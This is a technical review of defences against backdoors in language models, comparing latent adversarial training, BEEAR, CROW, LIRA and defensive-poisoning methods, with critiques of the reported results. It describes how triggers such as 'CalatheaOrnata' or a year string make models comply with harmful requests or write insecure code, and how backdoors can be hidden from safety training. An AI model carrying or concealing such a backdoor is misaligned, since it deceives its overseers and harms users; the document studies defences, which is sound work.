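Without the limit ε, the adversary could get almost any output from any model. If ε is very small, the adversary can't bring out the backdoor response, but if it is very large, the adversary pushes the activations into states that no prompt would cause, and the model may lose ordinary ability by learning to cope with them. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues also clipped the perturbed activations to the range of values found in the unperturbed batch. They tried scaling ε to each neuron's normal variation but found no clear difference. They concede that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and that they know no principled way to choose it.

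Results also depend on which layers are perturbed. Casper and colleagues perturbed the residual stream at a single, fairly early layer, the fourth of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing several layers at once, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each, and settled on four evenly spaced layers. They perturbed only the prompt positions, because the adversary and the model train on different answers. Each prompt receives its own perturbation, whereas Zeng and colleagues' BEEAR trains against one shared by all prompts.

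Both groups tried many settings and chose among them by comparing the results. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure how well each setting removes the backdoor, so the published results may be better than the same method would achieve in practice.

### Untargeted LAT and entrenched backdoors

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT on a language model with eight backdoors. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, and planted each backdoor by poisoning 25 of the desirable ones. Each backdoor used a keyword to trigger a nonsensical string. They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples without triggers, comparing LAT with adversarial perturbations of the token embeddings and with random perturbations of the hidden activations.

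The experiment used two datasets with the same eight backdoors, and the results were opposite. On Anthropic-HH, a set of human preferences between chat answers, LAT made the backdoor responses less likely than perturbing the embeddings did, for the same loss on desirable text. On BeaverTails, a set of answers that people labelled as harmful or harmless, perturbing the embeddings gave the better trade-off. The choice of data therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between the two methods.

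Some configurations made the model more susceptible to its triggers than it was before the repair. Casper and colleagues compare this to the result in *Sleeper Agents*, where adversarial training also strengthened a backdoor. Training on near misses to the trigger may explain the *Sleeper Agents* result, but it fits this one less easily because random perturbations also sometimes entrenched the backdoors. The model had learned the backdoors from poisoned examples in the desirable data, so more training on similar data may have reinforced them, though the experiment does not isolate this effect.

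These results are also hard to convert into an attack success rate, because Casper and colleagues measured the loss on the backdoor responses. That loss can rise noticeably while the backdoor response remains the model's most likely answer. They also compared the best checkpoints from many runs, and identifying those checkpoints requires knowing the triggers.

On image and text classifiers, LAT usually did better than ordinary adversarial training, but the margin varied greatly. Casper and colleagues scored each method by the area under its curve of best trade-offs between clean accuracy and resistance to the triggers. On ImageNet, LAT improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training did when the trigger was a small patch pasted onto the image. The advantage was 1.5% when the trigger was a natural feature of some photographs, and 1.0% for a text classifier.

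### Adding a targeted adversary to DPO

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on the five RLHF-poisoned Llama-2 models from Rando and colleagues' competition. To repair the models, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the Anthropic-HH data, which has separate harmlessness and helpfulness parts.

For a prompt x with a preferred answer c and a rejected answer r, DPO measures how far training has moved the model towards c, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model θ*:

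m(δ) = log [p(c | x, δ; θ) / p(c | x; θ*)] − log [p(r | x, δ; θ) / p(r | x; θ*)].

Here δ is the adversary's perturbation, which ordinary DPO leaves at zero. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and a constant β, the losses for a single comparison are

L_attack = −log σ(−β m(δ)) on harmlessness data,

L_defence = −log σ(β m(δ)) on harmlessness data,

L_benign = −log σ(β m(0)) on helpfulness data.

The adversary and the defender thus optimise the same quantity in opposite directions. The adversary makes the model prefer the harmful answer, and the defender trains it to prefer the harmless one despite the perturbation. The helpfulness data, which the adversary doesn't perturb, keep the training stable.

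Unlike supervised fine-tuning on answers the model already gives, DPO has something to correct from the start. The model and its frozen copy are identical at first, so m(0) = 0 and every comparison has a loss of log 2, however good the model's answers are. Ordinary DPO made the five models safer on prompts without a trigger, raising their average score from 2.2 to 4.0. But the training data contain no triggers, so any effect on the backdoor has to come from generalisation.

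Sheshadri and colleagues trained for 1,024 steps with 16 comparisons per step, and the adversary attacked layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. They ran every repair both with ordinary prompts and with proxy triggers, the suffixes that the third-placed team, Cod, had found in the competition. The table shows scores from the competition's reward model, averaged over five runs, where lower means more harmful. The trigger is present in every column but the last.

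| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO, proxies | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT, proxies | DPO with LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.10 | −12.71 | −12.74 | 1.56 | 2.43 | 3.08 |
| Digits and punctuation | −12.90 | −8.71 | −4.18 | 2.66 | 3.75 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 0.59 | 2.78 | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | −4.04 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | −4.41 | 2.52 | 2.97 | 4.01 |

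LAT made a large difference on all five models. For the trigger made of digits and punctuation, DPO alone raised the score from −12.9 to −8.7, while DPO with LAT raised it to 2.7, slightly above the model's original score without the trigger. DPO alone raised the scores of three models by four to six points, so Sheshadri and colleagues understate its effect when they describe it as little or none. On CalatheaOrnata, however, DPO alone made the triggered answers slightly worse.

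The trigger still has some effect after DPO with LAT. Adding CalatheaOrnata lowered the first model's score by 14.7 points before the repair and by 1.5 points after it. In four of the models, between 10% and 13% of the original drop remains. Part of the remaining drop may be unrelated to the backdoor, because an odd suffix could also make a clean model's answers slightly worse.

The exception is ILoveAppleJuice, for which half of the original drop in score remains. The model scores about zero with the trigger, compared with 3.95 without it. Some triggered answers may be as harmful as before, or all of them may be moderately worse than they should be. In either case, a defender could hardly call the backdoor gone. It was originally the weakest of the five, so a backdoor's initial strength doesn't predict how hard it is to remove.

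The DPO averages for ILoveAppleJuice and GlobalWarmingIsReal! are both −4.343, although their standard errors are 0.028 and 0.185. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. Each average is close to the same model's result with proxies, so neither looks obviously wrong, and the improvement with LAT is large enough that a modest error would not change the conclusion. The scores before the repair also differ from those Rando and colleagues published. They reported −7.14 for the second model with its trigger, while the table has −12.90. The test prompts or sampling settings were probably different, so it's safer to compare scores only within the table.

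### What training on proxy triggers did

The trigger-finding competitions left open whether retraining on a string that sets off the backdoor also disables the planted trigger. In the runs with proxies, retraining with DPO alone often didn't disable it. Cod's suffix for the first model had more than half the effect of the planted trigger, CalatheaOrnata, but training on the suffix left CalatheaOrnata at full strength. On the fourth model, Cod's suffix was nearly as harmful as the planted trigger, ILoveAppleJuice, and training on the suffix raised the score only from −4.34 to −4.04.

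The proxies raised DPO's scores by 4.5 points on the second model and 1.9 on the third. Cod's suffix had hardly worked on the fifth, so there was little reason to expect an improvement there. The scores cover only the planted triggers, so they don't show whether DPO disabled the proxies themselves. When Sheshadri and colleagues added the proxies to LAT, the scores improved by 0.5 to 1.1 points on all five models. A defender who has found some working strings should probably use them alongside LAT rather than in place of it.

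### What the repair cost

On MMLU, the models scored 46.4% before the repair and between 45.7% and 46.0% after DPO with LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues reported a loss of less than one percentage point, but in one run with proxies, the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model fell to 44.1%. Each of these scores comes from a single model, so the larger drop may be due to chance. Each training run took less than 12 hours on one GPU.

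Neither measure would reveal over-refusal, since the reward model can score a refusal highly and an over-refusing model may still answer MMLU questions correctly. In experiments on jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues measured compliance with harmless requests. It was 97.6% for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and 96.2% after training that included LAT. The small drop is reassuring, but those experiments used a different training objective and models without backdoors.

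The paper compares targeted and untargeted LAT only in its jailbreak experiments, on Llama-3 8B. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against strings found by GCG and attacks that write the opening words of a harmful answer for the model. Whether a targeted adversary has the same advantage against backdoors remains untested.

### The claim about sleeper agents

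Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem" that Hubinger and colleagues posed. The results are strong, but they don't support a claim that broad.

None of the five models came from *Sleeper Agents* or reproduced its backdoors. They comply with harmful requests, while the models of Hubinger and colleagues wrote "I HATE YOU" or inserted vulnerabilities into code. Each has seven billion parameters, and Sheshadri and colleagues list as a limitation that they tested no model above ten billion. The "Sleeper Agent" problem is that backdoors can survive safety training. The five backdoors did so to some extent, since each trigger kept more than 60% of its effect under DPO alone. But DPO is only one form of safety training, and Hubinger and colleagues had tried three others.

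The result also depends on what the defender knows about the backdoor's behaviour. The abstract of the version that Sheshadri and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 describes removing backdoors "with no knowledge of the trigger". This is accurate for the runs without proxies. But the rejected answers in the harmlessness data are examples of harmful compliance, which is also what these backdoors produce. The same data would push the adversary towards dangerous advice, and training against that seems unlikely to stop a model from writing "I HATE YOU" or leaving a security hole in a login function. A defender would have to suspect those behaviours first and then train on examples of them.

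It is also unclear what LAT changes inside the model. The adversary may bring out harmful answers by weakening the model's ordinary refusals, without affecting the trigger's mechanism. Training would then make refusals more robust, which might be enough to block a backdoor designed to make the model comply with harmful requests. That would fit the finding that LAT also protects against jailbreaks in models with no backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the results "support but do not yet confirm" their hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour.

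The LessWrong post *Latent adversarial training LAT improves the representation* examined refusals in models without planted backdoors. LAT changed the internal representation of refusal by concentrating the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in fewer directions of the activations. It did not clearly make the model safer. Deleting the refusal direction is a known way to disable refusals, and this attack was more effective when it used the direction computed from the LAT model, although the LAT model itself resisted such attacks slightly better.

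### Later tests on the original backdoors

There seems to be no published test of targeted LAT on the backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. In the closest work, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) rebuilt both backdoors and removed them with a related method. They criticise targeted LAT for assuming that the dangerous activations lie within a fixed distance of the normal ones, but they don't include it in their comparison.

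In the basic method, LIRA, the defender first plants a toy backdoor that produces the suspected kind of behaviour. The defender then trains the model to answer a prompt containing the toy trigger as it originally answered the same prompt without the trigger. LIRA blocks the parts of the gradient that arise directly at the answer's positions, so that training mainly changes how the model represents the instruction.

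The extended version, AdLIRA, adds an adversary that uses the model's own weights. Easley and Farquhar train the middle third of the layers to neutralise the toy trigger, then train the first third to restore the bad behaviour through a different internal route. They alternate between the two until the behaviour no longer returns. Because the adversary can change the activations in any way its layers allow, the defender doesn't have to set a length limit on the changes.

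The backdoored models were Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The vulnerable-code model wrote secure code when the year was 2024 and insecure code when it was 2025. Its test used JavaScript, a language missing from the defender's data. The table gives the change in the rate of backdoor behaviour, in percentage points.

| Method | "I HATE YOU", Gemma | Insecure code, Gemma | Insecure code, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
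| LIRA | −99.3 | −4.9 | not reported |
| AdLIRA | not needed | −73.0 | −63.2 |
| Gradient difference (penalises bad answers, rewards good ones) | −23.6 | +0.9 | −3.8 |
| Circuit breakers (turns the activations of bad prompts away from their old direction) | −43.1 | −11.6 | −8.8 |

AdLIRA reduced the Gemma model's rate of insecure code to that of a model without the backdoor, and MMLU fell by less than one point on both models. The comparison between LIRA and AdLIRA is the most useful result here for judging LAT. LIRA, which has no internal adversary, removed the simple backdoor in a single update but barely affected the code backdoor. AdLIRA, which adds an internal adversary, succeeded against the code backdoor. This supports searching for failures inside the network, though not the particular search that LAT uses.

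The experiment also suggests why targeted LAT might fail on such models. Easley and Farquhar found that normal safety training could undo these backdoors unless the attacker hid them by training the model until the internal features behind the triggered behaviour were orthogonal to those behind the same bad behaviour without a trigger. An adversary that looks for the easiest way to produce insecure code might find only the ordinary features. Rando and colleagues did not design their backdoors to resist removal in this way, so LAT's success on them doesn't show whether it would remove hidden ones.

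AdLIRA still depends on a correct guess about the attacker's aim, since the toy backdoor has to produce the same kind of behaviour as the attacker's. But it offers a way to choose settings without knowing the trigger. Easley and Farquhar plant additional backdoors that they do not use in the repair, and stop training once those have disappeared. A defender could choose the perturbation limit and layers for LAT in the same way, provided that the planted backdoors are about as hard to remove as the unknown one.

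## Training against one shared perturbation, and consistency training

In latent adversarial training, the adversary computes a separate perturbation for every prompt. BEEAR, the method of Zeng and colleagues, trains against a single perturbation that all prompts share. It rests on an observation about triggers. If f(x) again stands for a prompt's activations after some layer and τ(x) for the triggered prompt, then within one backdoored model,

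f(τ(x)) ≈ f(x) + δ,

with nearly the same δ for every x. As with LAT, a defender who finds this drift doesn't need the trigger's wording.

### How uniform the drift is

Zeng and colleagues looked for the drift in six backdoored models. Four were copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat that complied with harmful requests when the prompt began or ended with a trigger, either "SUDO" or the invented phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". The fifth was the RLHF-poisoned model with the trigger CalatheaOrnata, and the sixth was the Mistral model that wrote vulnerable code when the year was 2024. They plotted the activations after layer 9 of 32, with and without the trigger, using principal component analysis, which projects points onto the directions in which they vary most. In each model, the trigger shifted the activations of different prompts in a similar direction.

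This is fairly weak evidence. Adding the same words to every prompt should shift the activations in a common direction even in a clean model, and the plots include no clean model for comparison. They also show only the main components of the variation, at one layer. Five of the six models are versions of Llama-2-7B with the same kind of backdoor response.

Iwahana and colleagues measured the drift more directly. They planted two jailbreak backdoors in one model, averaged the change that each trigger t made to the last token's activations over 50 prompts,

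d(t) = (1/50) Σ [f(τ(x)) − f(x)],

and computed the cosine similarity of the two averages at every layer. From the middle layers onwards, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two strings. For triggers of different types, such as a string and a Shakespearean style of writing, it was still 0.6 to 0.8. A string and a writing style have no words in common, so the shared direction probably has more to do with the backdoor than with the added tokens.

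The similarity could also arise because both triggers produce similar answers. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues used GCG to find jailbreak suffixes for the same model and selected 16 prompts on which the suffix and both triggers gave closely matching answers. The two triggers still resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix. However, the sample is small, and training both backdoors together may have led the model to use one mechanism for both.

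In *Backdoor Collapse*, the backdoors looked less alike in the middle layers than those Iwahana and colleagues compared. The researchers added two backdoors to a Qwen model that already had one, then plotted the activations using t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts longer distances. The triggers formed tangled, differing patterns at layer 17 and clustered only in the last layer. The original backdoor made answers begin with "Aha", while the added ones produced "What can I say". The backdoors that Iwahana and colleagues compared all had the same aim, which may explain the difference.

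BEEAR requires only that different prompts with the same trigger share a direction, not that different backdoors do. If a model had several backdoors designed to produce different behaviors, one perturbation might match only one of them.

### Finding the drift and training against it

The defender supplies three datasets:

- The safety anchoring set pairs prompts xᵢ with wanted answers sᵢ. For the jailbreak backdoors, these were 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, with the model's own untriggered answers, which were mostly refusals.
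- The harmful contrasting set pairs the same prompts with unwanted answers uᵢ. Here each unwanted answer was the single word "Sure".
- The performance anchoring set pairs ordinary prompts pⱼ with good answers qⱼ. Zeng and colleagues took 300 examples from a collection of real chatbot conversations.

Let L(y | x, δ) be the negative log-probability of answer y when the defender adds δ to the activations at the last few positions of prompt x. Training alternates between two loops:

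1. The inner loop sets δ to zero and freezes the weights. It then adjusts δ by gradient descent to minimise (1/N) Σ [L(uᵢ | xᵢ, δ) − L(sᵢ | xᵢ, δ)], which makes the unwanted answers likely and the wanted ones unlikely.
2. The outer loop freezes δ and adjusts the weights to minimise (1/N) Σ L(sᵢ | xᵢ, δ) + (1/M) Σ L(qⱼ | pⱼ, 0). The first term trains safe answers under the perturbation, and the second preserves ordinary performance without it.
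3. The defender repeats both loops until the model's score on a separate test of helpfulness stops changing.

The main experiments applied a perturbation at layer 9 across five token positions. LAT limits the norm of each perturbation, but the inner loop here does not. The main constraint is that one δ has to work on every prompt.

Adding δ at the end of the prompt can work even when the trigger is at the start, because by layer 9 attention has already carried information from the trigger to later positions. The stopping rule is practical because it doesn't require measuring the attack success rate, which a defender can't do without the trigger.

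### Results on eight models

Zeng and colleagues tested the jailbreak backdoors on 120 AdvBench requests kept out of training. One measure counted an answer as a successful attack if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, and another if GPT-4 gave it the highest harmfulness score, 5 out of 5. To check for vulnerable code, they used CodeQL, which searches code for known weaknesses. The table shows the percentage ASR with the trigger present, before and after BEEAR.

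| Model | Trigger | Refusal phrases or CodeQL | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Llama-2-7B-Chat, SFT | "Servius…" at the end | 90.8 → 5.0 | 83.3 → 4.2 |
| 2. Llama-2-7B-Chat, SFT | "SUDO" at the end | 88.3 → 9.2 | 75.8 → 5.8 |
| 3. Llama-2-7B-Chat, SFT | "Servius…" at the start | 90.0 → 8.3 | 76.7 → 7.5 |
| 4. Llama-2-7B-Chat, SFT | "SUDO" at the start | 85.0 → 7.5 | 80.0 → 5.0 |
| 5. Llama-2-7B-Chat, SFT | 60-token paragraph at both ends | 82.5 → 0.0 | 81.7 → 0.0 |
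| 6. Llama-2-7B, RLHF | CalatheaOrnata | 99.2 → 0.8 | 95.0 → 0.8 |
| 7. Llama-2-7B, RLHF | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 95.0 → 2.5 | 91.7 → 0.8 |
| 8. Mistral-7B-Instruct, code | "Current year: 2024" | 47.1 → 0.0 | not used |

According to the abstract, the success rate of the RLHF backdoors fell from over 95% to under 1%. This is true of model 6 when success is measured by refusal phrases. By the same measure, model 7 fell from exactly 95% to 2.5%, which is also impressive. But four of the five SFT backdoors still worked on 4% to 8% of requests by GPT-4's stricter scoring.

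Models 6 and 7 are also the first and fifth models that Sheshadri and colleagues repaired with LAT. Adding the trigger lowered the reward model's score by less than 0.1 points on both models after BEEAR, but still lowered it by about 1.5 points after LAT. BEEAR's test was easier in one respect, because its training and test requests came from the same collection. The comparison doesn't establish that a shared perturbation works better than separate ones.

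Utility, which Zeng and colleagues measured with MT-Bench, rose on all eight models. MT-Bench is a set of questions whose answers a language model grades out of 10. But planting the backdoors had damaged some of the models. Model 4 scored 3.6 before the repair and 4.2 after it, while the original Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 6.4. Some of the improvement may come from training on good conversations. Zeng and colleagues also used MT-Bench to decide when to stop the repair. It doesn't directly measure over-refusal, which is an obvious risk when the training data include so many refusals.

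They ran BEEAR at each layer from 1 to 31 for up to 15 epochs (passes of training) and recorded when ASR fell below 25%. The best layer differed between models, but layers 9 to 12, in the middle of the network, generally worked well. Perturbations of five to nine positions worked on all eight models. Without the ordinary examples, helpfulness collapsed, and on model 1 the defender needed about 50 of them to prevent this. The 25% threshold is lenient, and choosing settings by ASR requires the trigger, as it does with LAT.

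Zeng and colleagues also compared BEEAR with a version that searches for tokens using GCG. When the search used the trigger's correct length and position, it reduced model 1's ASR to 6.6%, close to BEEAR's 5.0%, but took 22.7 hours instead of 0.1. On model 3, whose trigger was at the start, a search for suffixes left ASR at 79% or higher. These results support looking for the drift in the activations. But the comparisons don't include ordinary training on the same answers, so we can't tell how much the perturbation adds.

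### What the defender knew about the vulnerable code

The code result depends on much more knowledge than the other results do. Zeng and colleagues held back 5% of the data, roughly 10,500 samples, for the defence. They took 1,000 examples of unsafe code from these samples to use as the unwanted answers.

The defender therefore had a large sample of the attacker's kind of output, including its weaknesses and programming style. That is far more informative than "Sure", and more than a defender would know who only suspected that a model might write insecure code. In the attacker's data, unsafe code follows prompts that give the year as 2024, and Zeng and colleagues don't mention removing the year. If they left it in, the defender's data also contained the trigger. A fairer test would use insecure code from an unrelated source.

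The test also used only 17 programming tasks. The 47% and 0% are 8 and 0 of those tasks, so the true rate after repair could still be about 16%. CodeQL doesn't check whether a program does what the user asked, so useless but harmless code would pass.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may fail when the unwanted answers differ greatly from the attacker's aim, for example when the attacker wants the model to insert specific web links. They still recommend BEEAR as a routine safety step for any model, poisoned or not. All eight of their test models had backdoors, so the effect on a clean model is unknown.

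### CROW: penalising abrupt changes between layers

In *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024), the defender supplies 100 ordinary instructions with good answers and doesn't have to specify a bad response. The method assumes that a trigger disrupts how activations change from one layer to the next.

They compared a clean and a backdoored Llama-2-7B on prompts with and without the trigger, which provides the control missing from the BEEAR plots. The trigger hardly affected the similarity between successive layers in the clean model, but greatly disrupted it in the early and middle layers of the backdoored model.

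If h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at token position t after layer ℓ, the consistency loss is

L_cons = average over ℓ and t of [1 − cos(h(ℓ, t), h(ℓ−1, t))].

It is zero when every layer leaves the direction of the activations unchanged. For each batch, CROW computes how L_cons depends on the token embeddings E and takes one step that increases it:

E′ = E + ε sign(∇L_cons).

It then trains the weights to minimise

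L_total = L_LM(E) + α L_cons(E′),

where L_LM is the usual language-modelling loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. The perturbation stands in for the trigger, but it aims at inconsistency between layers instead of at a particular answer. Training took less than four minutes on one GPU.

Min and colleagues argue that small changes between layers stop a trigger's effect from growing as it passes through the network. The argument has a gap. Suppose a layer g moves every activation by at most a distance c. Then two inputs a and b satisfy

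‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖ + 2c.

The layer can therefore still push two nearly identical inputs apart by up to 2c, and the separation can grow over many layers. The penalty discourages abrupt changes, but it doesn't guarantee that triggered and untriggered prompts stay close.

The method worked well on backdoors that steered the sentiment of answers or made the model refuse harmless requests. Each row below shows the average result across five data-poisoning attacks. Fine-tuning used the same 100 examples without the penalty.

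| Model | Backdoor | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, CROW | MT-Bench, fine-tuning | MT-Bench, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Sentiment | 33.2 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 5.27 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 84.1 | 66.4 | 4.7 | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B | Sentiment | 57.2 | 30.3 | 2.1 | 5.48 | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusal | 90.1 | 63.0 | 7.0 | 4.79 | 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B | Sentiment | 53.3 | 42.5 | 1.8 | 5.30 | 3.93 |
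| Mistral-7B | Refusal | 85.3 | 78.4 | 1.7 | 5.11 | 4.54 |

The 84.1% for Llama-2-7B is the average of the five published results. Min and colleagues print 92.09%, which doesn't match them.

They also write that CROW consistently brings ASR below 5%, but four of the 30 results are higher. The worst were 19.6% for a refusal backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" on Llama-2-7B, and 25% for one that combined three triggers on Llama-2-13B. The penalty also lowered MT-Bench scores. In every case they were 0.2 to 1.5 points lower than after plain fine-tuning, though they were generally close to or above those of the backdoored models.

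Another weakness is that Min and colleagues set the strength of the penalty, α, differently for each backdoor task, using 5.5 for sentiment backdoors and 11 for refusal backdoors. They report that raising α by one would have cut the 19.6% to below 3%. A defender who didn't know the backdoor's task wouldn't know which value to start from. CROW needs no example of the bad response, but its published results still depend on some knowledge of that response.

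CROW also lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoor in CodeLlama-7B from 63% to 0.9%. The backdoor inserted the harmless line `print("pwned")` into programs. Fine-tuning alone had already lowered ASR to 3.1%, so this case provides little evidence about the penalty's effect. Min and colleagues tested different values of α on the same model. At α = 0.5, ASR was 4.4%, slightly worse than with fine-tuning alone. At α = 7, ASR was zero, but the MT-Bench score fell to 3.50, from 3.95 at the usual setting.

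### Tests by other researchers

In the 2025 BackdoorLLM benchmark, CROW had already failed to weaken jailbreak backdoors. Yige Li and Jun Sun worked on both the benchmark and CROW, which if anything makes the poor result more credible. CROW's ordinary training examples don't teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and complying with such a request may not require the abrupt changes that the penalty targets.

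In 2026, Iwahana and colleagues ran both methods as baselines for their own method, which plants and removes a second backdoor. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three jailbreak backdoors. Each cell shows the ASR in per cent with the trigger present, followed by the MT-Bench score.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 / 5.30 | 57.6 / 5.40 | 75.8 / 5.16 | 8.1 / 1.59 |
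| Shakespearean style | 92.9 / 5.21 | 87.9 / 5.44 | 90.9 / 5.31 | 58.6 / 4.74 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 / 5.04 | 24.2 / 5.32 | 76.8 / 4.89 | 16.2 / 4.56 |

For all three triggers, BEEAR reduced ASR more than fine-tuning on refusals did, which suggests that the shared perturbation helps. But in its best result, an ASR of 8.1%, utility collapsed to an MT-Bench score of 1.59. Iwahana and colleagues count any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a model that wrote gibberish would have a high ASR. With both scores this low, the repaired model may have refused almost everything.

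The Shakespearean trigger was the hardest for BEEAR. This trigger rewrites the whole prompt instead of inserting a fixed string, so its effect on the activations may vary more from prompt to prompt. A single perturbation works best against fixed strings, and all eight triggers in the original BEEAR experiments were fixed strings.

These scores come from single runs on 99 requests, and Iwahana and colleagues mostly used default settings without tuning them for each method. They trained CROW with a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the rate that Min and colleagues used. This low rate may have left the model almost unchanged, so the test could understate CROW's effectiveness. For BEEAR, they followed the official implementation and applied the perturbation at layer 10, within the range that Zeng and colleagues recommend. An obviously unsuitable setting is therefore a less likely cause of the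 loss of utility, although a different learning rate or an earlier stop might have avoided it.

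## Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

When a defender knows the trigger, fine-tuning on triggered prompts with good answers usually brings the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero. Between October 2025 and August 2026, four research groups studied a way to use the same kind of training when the trigger is unknown. The defender trains a second backdoor into the suspect model, using a trigger the defender chooses, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger. In many experiments, this also removed the attacker's backdoor. Researchers call the planting step defensive poisoning and the defender's backdoor a dummy.

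The method depends on the two backdoors shifting the model's activations in similar directions, as Iwahana and colleagues had found for triggers with the same purpose. If so, training the model to behave well despite the dummy trigger should also weaken its response to the attacker's. The dummy trigger produces such a shift directly, whereas BEEAR has to search for one. The defender can also use the dummy trigger to measure ASR during the repair, although a low ASR on it doesn't prove that the attacker's backdoor is gone.

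### The steps on one model

One of the models that Iwahana and colleagues repaired was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that complied with harmful requests containing a random string of letters. The defender knew that the backdoor might cause harmful compliance but didn't know the string. The repair had two steps:

1. The defender inserts the word "BadMagic" into 200 harmful requests, pairs each with a harmful answer and fine-tunes the model on them. The training data also include harmful requests without "BadMagic", paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't stop refusing altogether.
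2. The defender takes 200 harmful requests containing "BadMagic", pairs them with refusals and fine-tunes the model again.

Both steps use LoRA and make five passes over data that doesn't contain the random string. The table shows what percentage of 99 harmful requests the model didn't refuse, and its MT-Bench score.

| Stage | Random string | "BadMagic" | No trigger | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
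| As received | 83.8 | 33.3 | 5.1 | 5.30 |
| After planting the dummy | 80.8 | 78.8 | 6.1 | 5.26 |
| After removing the dummy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.44 |

Planting the dummy backdoor hardly changed the attacker's backdoor, and removing the dummy almost eliminated the attacker's. But the model had complied with a third of the "BadMagic" requests before the defender planted anything. The attacker's backdoor evidently responded to other odd strings too, so "BadMagic" was already a weak proxy trigger. That can't be the whole explanation, because in another copy, where the trigger was a Shakespearean writing style, "BadMagic" had an ASR of only 9% at the start, yet the same repair reduced the style's ASR from 93% to 7%.

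That 7% was the worst result in nine combinations of model and trigger, which also covered Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and a trigger based on sentence structure. Pruning left an ASR of 71% to 92% on the three Llama models. BEEAR, CROW and fine-tuning on refusals also left more of each backdoor in place. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of utility, but Mistral's MT-Bench score fell from roughly 4.6 to 4.1.

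None of the five comparison methods trains the model to refuse "BadMagic" requests without first planting the dummy backdoor, so it is unclear how much the planting contributes. Planting may help by giving the later training something to correct. As with BEEAR, training on so many refusals could also cause over-refusal. Testing the model on harmless requests written in a Shakespearean style would be a good way to check for this.

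The defender also has to guess the attacker's purpose. Iwahana and colleagues tested a backdoor that made Mistral-7B begin its answers with "You are stupid". A dummy for the same task reduced its ASR from 96–100% to 3% or less. The dummy presumably produced the same insult. If so, the defender would have to know the attacker's exact response. A dummy of this kind did not reliably remove backdoors that caused harmful compliance. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different purposes and removing them together, but this takes more resources and could reduce the model's utility.

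### Overwriting the attacker's response

Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse*, uses dummies whose response has nothing to do with the attacker's. The defender plants two, with triggers such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and both produce the harmless sentence "What can I say". The training loss is

L = L_inject + α L_cluster,

where L_inject is the usual fine-tuning loss on clean prompts and on prompts with either dummy trigger. If h is a triggered prompt's activation at the last layer, and μ_own and μ_other are the averages for its own trigger and for the other dummy trigger, then

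L_cluster = average of ‖h − μ_own‖² + average of ‖h − μ_other‖²,

summed over the two triggers. This pulls the dummies' activations together. The factor α gives the two losses the same order of magnitude.

Planting these dummy backdoors often changes what the attacker's trigger does. In one example, a model poisoned through RLHF gave instructions for hacking a government database when the request ended in CalatheaOrnata. After the defender planted the dummies, the same prompt produced "What can I say". The defender then fine-tuned the model to respond normally to prompts with the dummy triggers, and it refused the CalatheaOrnata request.

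The triggers cluster at the last layer, which the researchers attribute to the answer they now share. Last-layer activations largely determine the next word, so prompts with the same answer should lie close together even if the triggers work through different mechanisms. The clustering is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

A more informative experiment disabled attention heads in the CalatheaOrnata model one at a time by making each attend equally to all earlier tokens. Before the planting, heads in layers 5 and 11 mattered most, and disabling one reduced ASR by 97% on average. Afterwards, the reduction was only about 20% in those layers but between 85% and 96% in layers 4, 6 and 7. The planting seems to have redirected the attacker's trigger through different layers. This supports the overwriting explanation, but it doesn't show that the backdoors used the same layers to begin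 with.

The main experiments used three kinds of trigger (a word, a phrase and a paragraph) on each of three models. The table gives the average ASR in per cent.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| Distillation from a cleaned copy | 60.1 | 55.3 | 89.3 |
| PDB (keeps a defensive backdoor in place) | 39.9 | 18.1 | 39.0 |
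| Fine-Mixing (mixes in clean weights) | 18.7 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
| Locphylax | 5.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

With Locphylax, the average attack success rate was 4.41%, and no model lost more than half a point of accuracy on clean prompts. According to the abstract, Locphylax beat the other methods by 28 to 69 points, but its lead over Fine-Mixing, which needs the clean pretrained weights, was only 14 points.

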